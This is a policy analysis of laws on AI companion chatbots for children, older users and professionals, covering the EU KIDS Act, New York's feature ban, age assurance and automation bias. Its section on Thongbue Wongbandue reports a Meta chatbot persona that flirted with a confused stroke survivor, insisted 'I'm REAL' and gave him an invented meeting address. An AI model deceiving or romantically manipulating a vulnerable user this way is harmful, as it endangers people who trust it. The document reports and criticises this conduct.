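The European Parliament's *Report on the protection of minors online* argues that minors are more vulnerable to AI companions because their cognitive abilities are still developing. This is plausible. A seven-year-old probably finds it harder than an adult to remember that an AI companion that says it missed her feels nothing. A 13-year-old may know this but care more than an adult about being liked, which could make flattery more effective. A 17-year-old is close to an adult in most of these respects.

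A regulator can't tell from any of this how large the effects on children are. Among adults, using a warm chatbot for a month raised belief in AI consciousness by about five points out of 100. Among ten-year-olds, the rise might be several times larger, or it might be very small because their belief is already high.

Researchers could study this without giving any child a riskier product. With parents' consent, they could recruit teenagers who already use an AI companion, randomly switch half of them to a version without memory or declarations of affection, and compare the two groups' friendships and moods after several months. The EU's new proposal would make similar changes for every child at once.

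### Article 14 of the KIDS Act

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. It covers social media, video sharing, games and app stores as well as chatbots. Its duties apply unless a provider has established that a user is over 18 (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*).

Article 14 covers AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors. The text is milder than that because, as Roeingh points out, it does not ban companionship or emotional engagement. A friendly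 companion would therefore remain lawful if it was unlikely to make children emotionally dependent.

This test is much easier to meet than the AI Act's ban on manipulation, because an authority would not have to show significant harm. It would still have to predict an effect that nobody has measured in children. Roeingh suggests that ordinary attachment starts to become a problem when the chatbot acts upset that the child is leaving, presents itself as irreplaceable, or draws the child away from other people. An inspector can test for all of these in an afternoon. If the Commission listed them in guidelines as presumed breaches, companies would know what to remove, and authorities would need to make the harder argument about likely dependence only for subtler designs.

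Roeingh also sees a gap in the proposal because Article 14 does not expressly mention model training, which often produces the agreeable, human-like manner that children respond to. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because a provider must avoid the prohibited behaviour whatever caused it, including training that rewards long conversations. But mentioning training explicitly would make it easier for an inspector to demand the training records.

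Providers would have to assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards. Monitoring matters more than the initial assessment because dependence may take months of use to appear. Yet the proposal exempts micro and small enterprises from monitoring. A company's size is a poor guide to its influence, because a dozen people can run a companion app with a million users by renting another company's model. An exemption based on the number of child users would make more sense.

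The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) supports the proposal but asks for protections that are clearly defined, independently verified and enforceable. In September 2026, California's governor signed a law that requires developers to identify the dangers their chatbots pose to children, document their efforts to remove those dangers, and let an independent auditor check their compliance, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

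Article 14 also covers chatbots inside other products. A social network, video service or game could not activate one automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it, and opting out would have to be easy. This seems to fit how children use AI, since in the French results more 11- and 12-year-olds regularly used AI in social media than used AI companions. An inspector could also check compliance easily by creating an account and looking at the screen.

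Enforcement would be split between authorities under the AI Act, which would supervise chatbots, and those under the Digital Services Act, which would supervise social networks. A complaint that Snapchat had promoted My AI to a 13-year-old could therefore involve both. Galissaire notes that consumer law might also apply.

### Should a child's chatbot forget?

Article 14 would, by default, stop a chatbot from reusing what it learned in a minor's earlier conversations. According to Roeingh, the proposal's two reasons are that memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and that it can reinforce harmful patterns over time. The privacy reason is sufficient on its own. The evidence that memory increases attachment is weaker, since memory made little difference in the month-long trial with adults.

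Forgetting has a cost when the signs of danger are small. Suppose the odds that a particular child is in serious danger are 1 to 200, and that a certain kind of remark, such as a mention of not sleeping, is three times as common among children in danger as among others. One such remark raises the odds to 3 to 200, a probability of about 1.5%, which would not justify alerting anyone. Five independent remarks on five different days would raise the odds much further:

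(1 / 200) × 3⁵ = 243 / 200

That is a probability of about 55%. A chatbot that forgot everything each evening would estimate 1.5% five separate times and miss the pattern. The true probability would be lower than 55% because real remarks are not independent. For example, a child who sleeps badly will also say that she is tired. But a chatbot without memory would still miss the pattern, and the experiment with scattered cues showed that most models already miss such patterns within a single conversation.

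The proposal's safety exception clearly helps a child who disclosed suicidal thoughts last night. It may not cover the five small remarks, because none of them looks necessary for safety on the day the child makes it. The final law could settle this by letting providers keep possible warning signs for a short, fixed period.

Providers could also let a crisis system read the warning signs stored in memory while preventing the companion from using them to seem closer to the child. OpenAI's safety summaries already work roughly like this. The separation would be imperfect, because a chatbot that follows up on last night's disclosure will seem to care, whichever system prompted it. That is a minor drawback compared with the benefit of noticing a child at risk.

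The memory rule would also make chatbots less useful for schoolwork. Because it applies to general-purpose chatbots, a homework assistant could not, by default, remember that a student keeps confusing sine and cosine. The words "by default" suggest that someone could switch memory on, and the rule's effect depends largely on who that is. If an 11-year-old can do it with one tap, the rule will protect few children of that age. But requiring a parent's permission seems excessive for a 17-year-old revising for exams. Teenagers could also get around the rule by pasting in a summary of earlier chats, as some adult users of Claude do.

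### New York's list of banned features

New York's law avoids the question of dependence by listing a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" and banning them for users under 18. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so companies have about nine weeks to comply.

New York's law bars chatbots from telling a child that they are real people, are alive or have human emotions (Stanciuc, 2026, *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*). They also may not claim a romantic, personal or professional relationship with the child, ask unprompted emotional questions, or encourage the child to keep secrets from parents. The law also bans sexually explicit content and the promotion of suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drug or alcohol use. The law firm Fox Rothschild lists further bans on flattery and on replies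 framed as the chatbot's personal opinions.

The law calls these "features", but it defines most of them by what the chatbot writes, which makes it much easier to enforce than Article 14. In Roeingh's example of the lonely child, "I missed you" implies both an emotion and a personal relationship, so a single message might prove a violation in New York. A European authority would have to show that the product was likely to make children dependent. But New York's approach is closer to output filtering, and Keller's objection to disguised speech rules applies fully to it. A later section covers the free-speech challenges to such laws.

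The list is also vague in places. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted by ABC News, asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a 12-year-old solves an equation well, telling her so is accurate praise, but a cautious company might remove it to avoid being accused of flattery. The ban on unprompted emotional questions could do more damage. If a boy apologises for being slow because he hasn't slept, a good reply might ask whether he is all right, but a company afraid of penalties could train its model not to ask.

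The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* includes a section on rulemaking, so officials could fix this by stating that a reasonable response to signs of distress is never a violation. They should do it before January because companies are changing their products now.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. That could mean $25,000 for a prohibited feature or $25 million for a thousand prohibited messages, depending on how a court counts violations. Other remedies include shutting down the chatbot and destroying unlawfully collected data and any models trained on that data. Losing a model would be far worse for a large developer than paying a fine.

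### Other ways to draw the line

Connecticut's rule for minors depends on whether a companion chatbot is foreseeably capable of offering mental health services. Almost any modern model can discuss anxiety at length unless its developer has trained or instructed it not to. The test therefore pushes companies to restrict such conversations in advance, and a company can't defend itself by arguing that the model rarely has them. A frightened teenager may then get a refusal when a few sensible words and a referral would have helped.

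China bans virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors. The ban is based on the role a product offers, which is easy to identify when an app advertises a boyfriend or an older sister, but the ban is less useful when a general-purpose chatbot gradually takes on that role without a label. The UK government plans to restrict chatbots' intimate functions for children and will face the same difficulty in defining which functions are intimate.

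| Rule | What it restricts for minors | What an authority would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 (proposed) | Simulated relationships likely to create dependence | The likely effect on children |
| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 (proposed) | Reuse of earlier conversations by default | What the system stores and loads |
| New York | A dozen features, including claimed emotions and flattery | What the chatbot wrote |
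| Connecticut | Companions capable of offering mental health services | What the chatbot could foreseeably do |
| China | Virtual partners and relatives | The role the product offers |

A ban on particular roles and statements works quite well alongside a duty based on effects. The ban can deal with obvious cases from the first day, and the duty can cover designs that nobody thought to list. If the rules relied only on an effect that takes months to measure, the first children to use a product would have little protection.

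### How can a provider tell who is a child?

California requires its three-hour reminders only for users a company knows are minors, which gives the company a reason not to learn users' ages. New York and the KIDS Act reverse this incentive. New York bans the listed features for anyone whose age the company hasn't checked, and the KIDS Act treats users as minors until age assurance shows otherwise.

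Age assurance means estimating or verifying a person's age. Verification relies on proof, such as an identity document. Estimation infers age from other evidence, and an EU official quoted by Euractiv gave behaviour and bank card information as examples. Under the proposal, social networks and video services would have to verify the ages of people opening new accounts and estimate those of existing users. Chatbots would have to use some form of age assurance.

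The Commission has an age verification app based on a technique called a zero-knowledge proof. In a typical system, a trusted body first checks the user's date of birth and puts a signed credential on her phone. When a chatbot requires proof of age, the phone produces a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential with a date of birth at least 18 years ago. The chatbot's provider can check the proof but learns only that she is old enough, not her name or birthday. This solves most of the privacy problem with the provider, but it doesn't show who is holding the phone, so a child could still use a parent's.

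Estimating age is more convenient but makes more mistakes near the age limit. The table assumes a method whose estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of three years, so about two-thirds fall within three years of the true age. These numbers are invented, but any such method involves the same trade-off. A provider can treat people as adults if they seem at least 18, or add a safety margin and require them to seem at least 23.

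| True age | Treated as an adult if the limit is 18 | Treated as an adult if the limit is 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 17 | 37% | 2% |
| 21 | 84% | 25% |
| 25 | 99% | 75% |
| 30 | Nearly 100% | 99% |

The lower limit lets more than a third of 17-year-olds through. The higher limit stops nearly all of them, but it also stops three-quarters of 21-year-olds, who would then have to prove their age another way. Age estimation is therefore quite good at identifying 12-year-olds but poor at telling 17-year-olds from young adults. This fits the likely risks fairly well, since a mistake about a 12-year-old is probably worse than one about a 17-year-old.

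These age checks reduce adults' privacy. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the New York bill would require all users, including adults, to pass an age check before using standard AI functions. The final law requires companies to offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that does not rely only on a government ID, and to delete the age data after use.

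These safeguards help, but the objection still has some force for companion chatbots. People tell them about affairs, depression and their sexuality, so linking an identity document to such an account is riskier than showing one to buy wine. An adult in New York who refuses every age check can still use a chatbot without the banned features. Missing those features matters little to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, but it is a real loss for someone who wants a companion and has good reason to stay anonymous. Regulators could reduce this loss by requiring providers to accept a zero-knowledge proof of age wherever one is available. Estimating age from conversations would be worse, because the provider would have to analyse what users tell the chatbot in confidence.

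### Should parents decide instead?

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that efforts to deal with violent or sexual content, long hours of use and one-sided attachments should start with parents. ITIF says good parental controls suit different families and children better than bans or sweeping restrictions. In April 2026, US Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced the *Children’s Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (CHATBOT Act), which would require family accounts for children who use chatbots and verifiable parental consent for teenagers. ITIF considers the bill flawed but right to emphasise parents.

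A parent may know that a shy 14-year-old uses a chatbot to rehearse conversations before having them with classmates, but no regulator can know that. An industry group warned that New York's law could cut teenagers off from tutoring tools. That worry is reasonable for a product that calls itself a child's maths tutor, because of the ban on claiming a professional relationship, though the company could probably keep the lessons and drop the claim.

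But parents can only manage the use they know about, and in the French survey they substantially underestimated younger children's use. Only 32% felt they had enough support to guide their children, and 42% said they had none. Parental controls are also a poor safeguard for a child who is having trouble with a parent. A girl whose father hits her may be safer if she can ask a chatbot for help without his permission.

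Parental controls still require age checks, because a provider must know that an account belongs to a child before it can ask for a parent. Parents also can't see from a settings page whether a developer rewarded its model during training for keeping children talking. It makes sense for companies to remove designs that no family would choose, such as chatbots that plead with children to stay, and for parents to decide about time limits and the chatbot's memory.

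### Should younger children have access at all?

Some critics think the KIDS Act does too little. It would generally bar children under 13 from holding their own social media accounts, allow those aged 13 and 14 a limited account that a parent sets up, and let those aged 15 and over open their own. The proposal sets no such minimum age for chatbots or AI companions, although parents would have to enable and control access for children under 13. Galissaire asks why a 12-year-old should be able to use an AI companion under supervision but not hold a social media account, and says any difference should rest on evidence about the risks.

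The European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors* reports that MEPs wanted a minimum age of 16 for AI companions as well as social media, unless parents gave permission. Supporters of a minimum age can argue that the evidence may take years, and that waiting for it would harm children who became dependent in the meantime.

The proposal's approach is close to what the Commission's own advisers recommended. In its July 2026 report, a panel on child safety online chaired by Fegert and Melchior said that children under 13 should not have unsupervised access to social media or other services, including AI companions, according to MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026). The panel also wanted companies to have to prove that their products are safe for minors. Supervised access would be a reasonable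 compromise if parents could supervise well, but the French survey gives reason to doubt that they can. For children under 13, a stricter rule for products sold as companions seems justified, because those products offer less of the practical help that children would lose under a ban.

The case for a ban is weaker for 13- to 17-year-olds, and the proposal's bigger fault is that it treats them all alike. A 13-year-old and a 17-year-old would have the same limit on the AI's memory and the same protection against simulated relationships, even though the social media rules distinguish between them. The 17-year-old will have full adult access within months, so it would be better to let her loosen some of the settings gradually.

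A higher minimum age for companion chatbots would also not protect an 11-year-old who confides in the chatbot she uses for homework. Roeingh criticises the proposal for defining companions and general-purpose chatbots separately, because the same duties apply to both and it is hard to predict which definition a chatbot will fall under. Identical duties benefit children, since a company can't avoid them by calling its companion an assistant.

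## Are older people more exposed than other adults?

A law can treat everyone under 18 as a child because nearly all ten-year-olds are less mature than nearly all adults. No comparable change happens to everyone at 65. Recent studies give little support to the common assumption that older users trust chatbots too readily and miss their mistakes. Somewhat better evidence suggests that people with weaker cognitive function are easier to persuade. In the best-documented death of an older chatbot user, the man had been suffering bouts of confusion for months.

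### Trust and errors

*Personality over Precision* (2025), a study of people who use ChatGPT to search for information, found that adults over 55 used it less often than younger people. Trust was highest among those aged 30 to 40, who also found ChatGPT the most human-like. *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice from chatbots, found no significant link between age and trust.

Older people may even be better than other adults at doubting a wrong answer. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), 205 people rated their trust in an AI's answers to 40 questions. The AI got 30 of them wrong and defended each wrong answer with a plausible explanation. Participants aged 65 and over lowered their ratings most for the misleading explanations, while those aged 18 to 24 hardly lowered theirs.

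However, few of the participants were over 65, and those recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk had each completed at least 500 earlier tasks there. A 70-year-old who has done that many online tasks is probably much more comfortable with computers than most people her age. Other online studies have the same problem, so they may miss the older people who are most at risk.

Experience with the technology seems to matter in its own right. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when a chatbot gave wrong answers, people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to end up with the right answer, and people who understood chatbots better were more likely to. If older people are at a disadvantage here, part of it should shrink as today's 50-year-olds grow old, because many of them already use chatbots at work, but any part due to cognitive decline will not shrink for that reason.

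Many older people are already wary of AI. Some participants in *Exploring Expectations, Ethical Dimensions, and Values for Voice-Enabled AI Assistants* had heard that AI invents answers to satisfy its users, and one said they would stop using it after a "totally crazy" reply. In *AI virtual digital human influencers vs. human influencers*, older viewers of short health videos could not reliably tell artificial presenters from real ones, but they still judged the advice against their own knowledge of health.

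### Do older people change their minds more easily?

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, tested 74 people aged 65 to 83 and 56 students aged 19 to 28 in Japan. Each participant judged whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley, once by pulling a switch and once by pushing a man off a footbridge, in either order. They then watched a recording of ChatGPT arguing against their answer, read the argument aloud and judged again.

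In the switch dilemma, 39% of the older group and 23% of the younger group reversed their judgement. In the footbridge dilemma, 41% and 32% did. If age made no difference, a gap this large would still appear about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence. However, the older group moved significantly further on the six-point scale in the switch dilemma, though not in the footbridge dilemma.

In the footbridge dilemma, older people who reversed their judgement scored lower on nine of ten cognitive tests than those who did not, although the overall difference was only borderline significant. There was no such pattern in the switch dilemma. No participant reported a history of dementia, so the finding concerns ordinary differences between healthy people. Serious impairment could have a much larger effect.

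Neither trust in AI nor previous use of chatbots predicted who would change their mind. But only nine of the older participants had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and only nine of the younger ones hadn't, so the study could barely separate the effect of age from that of unfamiliarity with chatbots. It also had no group that heard the same argument from a person, or that reconsidered without hearing an argument. These dilemmas have no agreed answer, so a reversal was not a mistake and may have been a sensible response to a good argument.

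The much larger experiments with expert persuaders do not settle the question either. Of the 14 characteristics that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, only prior agreement and prior knowledge of the issue reliably changed the AI's lead over human persuaders. Their main results give no separate figure for older people, and the AI's lead could be the same at every age even if older people were much easier to persuade. For example, if the AI moved 30-year-olds by 13 points and human persuaders moved them by 7, while the figures for 70-year-olds were 20 and 14, the lead would be 6 points in both groups. Costello and colleagues directly measured how much people's beliefs changed in their conspiracy experiments and found no reliable difference by age.

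### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

In *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz (2025) reconstructed the case from family interviews and the full chat transcript. Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef in New Jersey, had a stroke in 2017 and never regained the concentration he needed to cook. By early 2025, at 76, he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

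On Facebook Messenger he began talking to "Big sis Billie", a persona that Meta had created. His first message was the letter "T", and the chatbot flirted with him from then on. He told it that he had had a stroke and was confused. It said it had feelings for him and suggested that they meet. When he asked repeatedly whether it was real, it replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave him a street address in New York and a door code.

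On 25 March his wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip, and Linda hid his phone. The police said they could not stop him from leaving, but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. That evening he set off for the station with a suitcase. He fell near a car park, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

His confusion explains more of this than his age does. He wasn't living alone, and he had long used Facebook to talk to friends in Thailand. Linda knew so little about AI that she answered "It's a what?" when their daughter identified the chatbot, but she had suspected from the start that someone was deceiving him.

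Reuters later won a Pulitzer Prize for its reporting on Meta's chatbots and fraudulent adverts, according to the OECD's *Meta's AI Chatbots Expose Users to Harm, Reuters Wins Pulitzer for Investigation* (2026).

### Which rules could have helped?

The AI disclosures had already failed. The chat opened with a line saying that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed that line off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under the persona's name in small type, near a blue tick that Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic. IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?* reports that New York's governor condemned Meta after Reuters published the story. But New York's AI companion law, which took effect that November, would probably have added little even if he had lived there. His chat already opened with a notice, and the transcript is only about a thousand words long, probably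 too short to trigger the law's three-hour reminder.

The best moment to intervene was when he asked whether Billie was real. Washington's law and the European Commission's guidelines both deal with false answers to that question, but they came too late for him. His daughter thinks an honest answer would probably have deterred him.

This is also a case that output filtering could have handled well. "I'm REAL" is false in any conversation where the user sincerely wants to know, and a filter could have caught the invented address too. Meta had no rule requiring either to be blocked. Its internal chatbot standards ran to more than 200 pages, but Horwitz found nothing in them that restricted claims to be human or invitations to meet in person.

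Even earlier, a design rule could have kept a persona like this from starting a romance with a user who hadn't asked for one. A safety system could also have used the warning signs in his messages, which were often garbled and described his stroke and confusion.

After Reuters asked about the standards, Meta removed passages that allowed romantic role-play with children. When the article appeared in August 2025, its rules still allowed such role-play with adults. Four months after his death, Meta's personas were still telling a reporter that they were real and suggesting dates.

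### Who counts as vulnerable?

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban has the same requirements of distorted behaviour and significant harm as the Act's general ban on manipulation, but an authority does not have to prove that the system used a manipulative or deceptive technique.

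Old age alone does not meet this test. If a chatbot uses the same sales trick on everyone and a healthy woman of 76 falls for it, the chatbot has not exploited anything connected with her age. The Commission's guidelines exclude loneliness as a specific social situation because anyone can be lonely, but say that exploiting it may break the general ban.

Under Article 5(3) of the EU's 2005 directive on unfair practices, an authority can judge a practice by its effect on the average member of a vulnerable group instead of the average consumer. This applies when the practice is likely to distort the decisions only of a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could reasonably foresee this. For a confused stroke survivor, the authority would ask whether the average person in his condition would believe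 "I'm REAL", which is much easier to answer than whether the average consumer would. In its 2021 guidance, the Commission also recognises vulnerability that depends on context, not only on the listed traits.

The table compares these tests with the article on older users in China's rules for companion chatbots.

| User | AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | 2005 directive, Article 5(3) | China, Article 15 |
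|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy woman of 76 | Only if the system exploits a weakness linked to her age | Only if the practice works on people her age in particular | Covered |
| A man of 76, confused after a stroke | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A man of 50 with early dementia | Covered, through disability | Covered, through infirmity | Not covered |
| A woman of 50, lonely after her husband's death | Probably not covered | Possibly, under the guidance | Not covered |

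An age test is simple to apply, but it includes the first person and leaves out the last two. A test based on circumstances can cover the widow, but the authority then has to show that the provider could have known about her situation. This is easier to show for chatbots than for most products, because people tell chatbots about their circumstances.

Article 5(3) of the proposed Digital Fairness Act also covers vulnerable consumers. If the law itself named circumstances such as bereavement in its test for vulnerability, that test would bind the courts, unlike the Commission's guidance.

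If Wongbandue had lived in Europe, the AI Act's test would have covered him because of his age and impairment. Meta could still have argued that his fall in a car park was an accident. The counterargument would be that some kind of serious harm was reasonably likely once a confused man set out alone at night for an address the chatbot had made up.

### What China's rules say about older users

Few rules mention older users. Most of the American companion laws single out minors, and in most of the debate "vulnerable users" means children. China's rules are unusual in having an article about older people.

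Article 15 is mild. According to City-Yuwa's translation, it requires providers to guide older people towards healthy use, display safety risks prominently, respond promptly to their questions and requests for help, and protect their legal rights. Safety assessments must also cover the measures that protect older people. Another article encourages companies to develop companionship for them, so the government sees these products partly as a benefit.

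The December 2025 draft was much stricter. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) and Mayer Brown (2026) both describe a duty to help older users name an emergency contact and to alert that contact to any threat to the user's life, health or property. The draft also banned services that simulated an older user's relatives or specific acquaintances.

The final rules dropped the proposed ban on simulated relatives for older people. They forbid virtual relatives only for minors, so a company may offer an 80-year-old a simulated son, subject to the general bans on manipulation and induced dependence. The rules kept the duty to alert an emergency contact, but it covers users of every age and applies only in serious cases.

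Dropping the ban was defensible. The ban would have stopped an AI from posing as a grandson to ask for money, but it would also have stopped a widow from talking to a simulation of her husband. Chinese law generally counts people as older from 60, so the ban would have applied to a widow of 61 but not to one of 59. A better rule would let adults of any age choose such a simulation, but forbid the simulation from asking for money or claiming to be the real person.

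Dong and Wang criticise the final rules for sorting users only into minors, adults and older people. They point out that China's Civil Code considers mental condition as well as age in deciding who can make legal decisions, and they want the chatbot rules to do the same. This would cover a 50-year-old man with dementia. But it would also require companies to find out about their users' mental health, which would lead to errors and loss of privacy.

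### Protecting people without talking down to them

Suppose one in ten people over 65 has a serious cognitive impairment. A restriction on everyone over 65 would then limit nine people who don't need it for each one who might need it, and would miss every younger person with the same condition.

Those nine people have benefits to lose. *Empowerment or disempowerment?* describes a growing group of well-educated older adults who use AI at home for everyday advice on diet, sleep and exercise. Tamura and colleagues cite earlier work in which searching for information with a chatbot made decisions feel easier for older people. It is less clear whether companion chatbots relieve loneliness in old age. The month-long trials found no clear effect in adults generally, but that is a poor guide to what would happen to a woman of 85 who rarely leaves her flat. Linda Wongbandue, who has more reason than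 most to object to these products, told Horwitz that she could see a case for companions that help people of her age with depression, but she objected to the romance.

Most of the protections that would have helped her husband could apply to everyone without insulting anyone. A competent user loses nothing if a chatbot says it is a machine when asked, keeps its AI label on the screen and never invents an address for a meeting.

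Alerts to relatives need more care. A daughter who is alerted whenever her mother spends money may prevent a fraud, but she may also be the person taking the money. Providers could let users of any age choose a trusted contact and decide in advance what would trigger a call. Someone who has just had a stroke, or who has watched a parent develop dementia, could then make these choices while still well enough.

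## Why do professionals over-rely on AI advice, and what do their duties achieve?

In experiments, doctors follow a good deal of wrong advice from AI, even after a course on its limits. How much they follow depends partly on how the system presents its answers. Doctors and lawyers would be expected to need less protection from chatbots than most people, because their training helps them recognise bad advice and their professions expect them to check it. But the law does more to hold professionals responsible for mistakes than to prevent them.

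### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation, long before chatbots. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* separates errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. A psychologist makes an error of commission if she accepts a chatbot's diagnosis of anxiety when the patient's history points to a thyroid problem, and an error of omission if she doesn't ask about suicide because the chatbot's summary didn't mention it.

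The usual explanation is limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot else to think about. Effort matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested labels for data and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI.

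Some reliance on AI advice is reasonable, since a family doctor with ten minutes per patient gains nothing from a chatbot if she has to redo all its work. Chatbots may lead to more over-reliance than older software did, because a fluent explanation can sound more certain than the evidence justifies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

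### How much does over-reliance cost?

Two rates describe how well someone uses advice. Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice they accept, and under-reliance is the share of right advice they reject. If an AI is right in a proportion p of cases, then:

accuracy = p(1 − u) + s[pu + (1 − p)(1 − o)]

Here o is over-reliance, u is under-reliance, and s is the share of rejected cases that the professional then gets right.

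Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. A doctor accepts 95% of its correct advice and 70% of its wrong advice. When she rejects the advice, she gets 80% of the cases right.

- She accepts right advice in 85.5 cases and gets them all right.
- She rejects right advice in 4.5 cases and gets 3.6 of them right.
- She accepts wrong advice in 7 cases and gets them all wrong.
- She rejects wrong advice in 3 cases and gets 2.4 of them right.

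Her accuracy is 91.5%. The table shows how it changes with her habits.

| How the doctor uses the AI | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it every time | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| As in the example | 95% | 70% | 91.5% |
| Catches more of its mistakes | 95% | 30% | 94.7% |
| Becomes more suspicious of everything | 75% | 30% | 91.1% |

The last row shows how a blanket disclaimer could leave her slightly worse off than when she started.

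In this example, "rejecting" advice means setting it aside and working the case out afresh, which can lead to the same answer. The example simplifies by assuming that she does equally well on the cases the AI got right and those it got wrong, though the AI's mistakes are probably concentrated in hard cases. It also counts all errors as equally serious and leaves out the time she spends.

Better AI makes her checking less useful. If the AI were right in 99 cases out of 100 and she kept the habits of the original example, her accuracy would be 98.25%, lower than the AI's own. In those 100 cases, she would reject about five right answers and have less than a one-in-three chance of catching the wrong one. Checking would be worthwhile only if she could tell which answers to doubt, or if the few errors she caught were much more serious than those she introduced.

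*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to GPT-4 helped doctors diagnose patients' conditions. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), it did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In two later trials, doctors did better with AI than without it, but did not clearly beat the AI alone.

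### What doctors do with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most direct test, a trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. In the trial, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Half the doctors had error-free recommendations, and the other half had recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

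Doctors given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, give or take about six. The doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Nobody had to use the AI, but about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

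Only half the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group working without AI, so this gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. A doctor who would have missed a diagnosis anyway also scores lower than one given the right answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline, and wrong AI recommendations significantly reduced their accuracy below it.

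Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of mistake separately in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They had 46 doctors working in dermatology answer questions alone, then again after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor deferred to the AI in 17 of 48 cases (35%). When the doctor was wrong and the AI was right, the doctor didn't adopt the AI's answer in 36% of cases. These rates leave out cases where doctor and AI were both right or both wrong at the start, so they aren't directly comparable with the 70% in the worked example.

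These doctors used some judgement, since people who deferred to the machine automatically would have accepted its advice nearly every time. They also got much more benefit than harm from the advice. Whether that is acceptable depends on the patients' conditions, because abandoning one correct diagnosis of melanoma may do more harm than several improved diagnoses of rosacea do good.

Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring but less informative. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some specialists saw patients who had first used a chatbot called PreA. If these specialists had copied PreA's assessments, their notes should have looked different from the other group's, but a classifier could barely tell them apart better than chance. The specialists might have checked the assessments carefully, ignored them, or agreed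 with them anyway. The trial didn't plant errors, so it can't show what they would have done with a bad assessment.

### Do expertise, training and time help?

Experienced professionals are less likely to follow wrong AI advice, but many still do. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The difference between the groups is large, although the experiment did not test a chatbot and an error rate of 12 in 40 is high.

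A smaller study had similar results. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 residents on simulated breast-imaging cases and found that more advanced training cut the odds of automation bias by about 90%, though with so few residents, the true effect could be much smaller.

Besides their medical training, the doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken a course on AI that covered what language models get wrong, and they were still misled. Since all of them had taken the course, the trial can't show how much it helped. It does show that 20 hours of AI training, far more than most employers are likely to provide, isn't enough protection.

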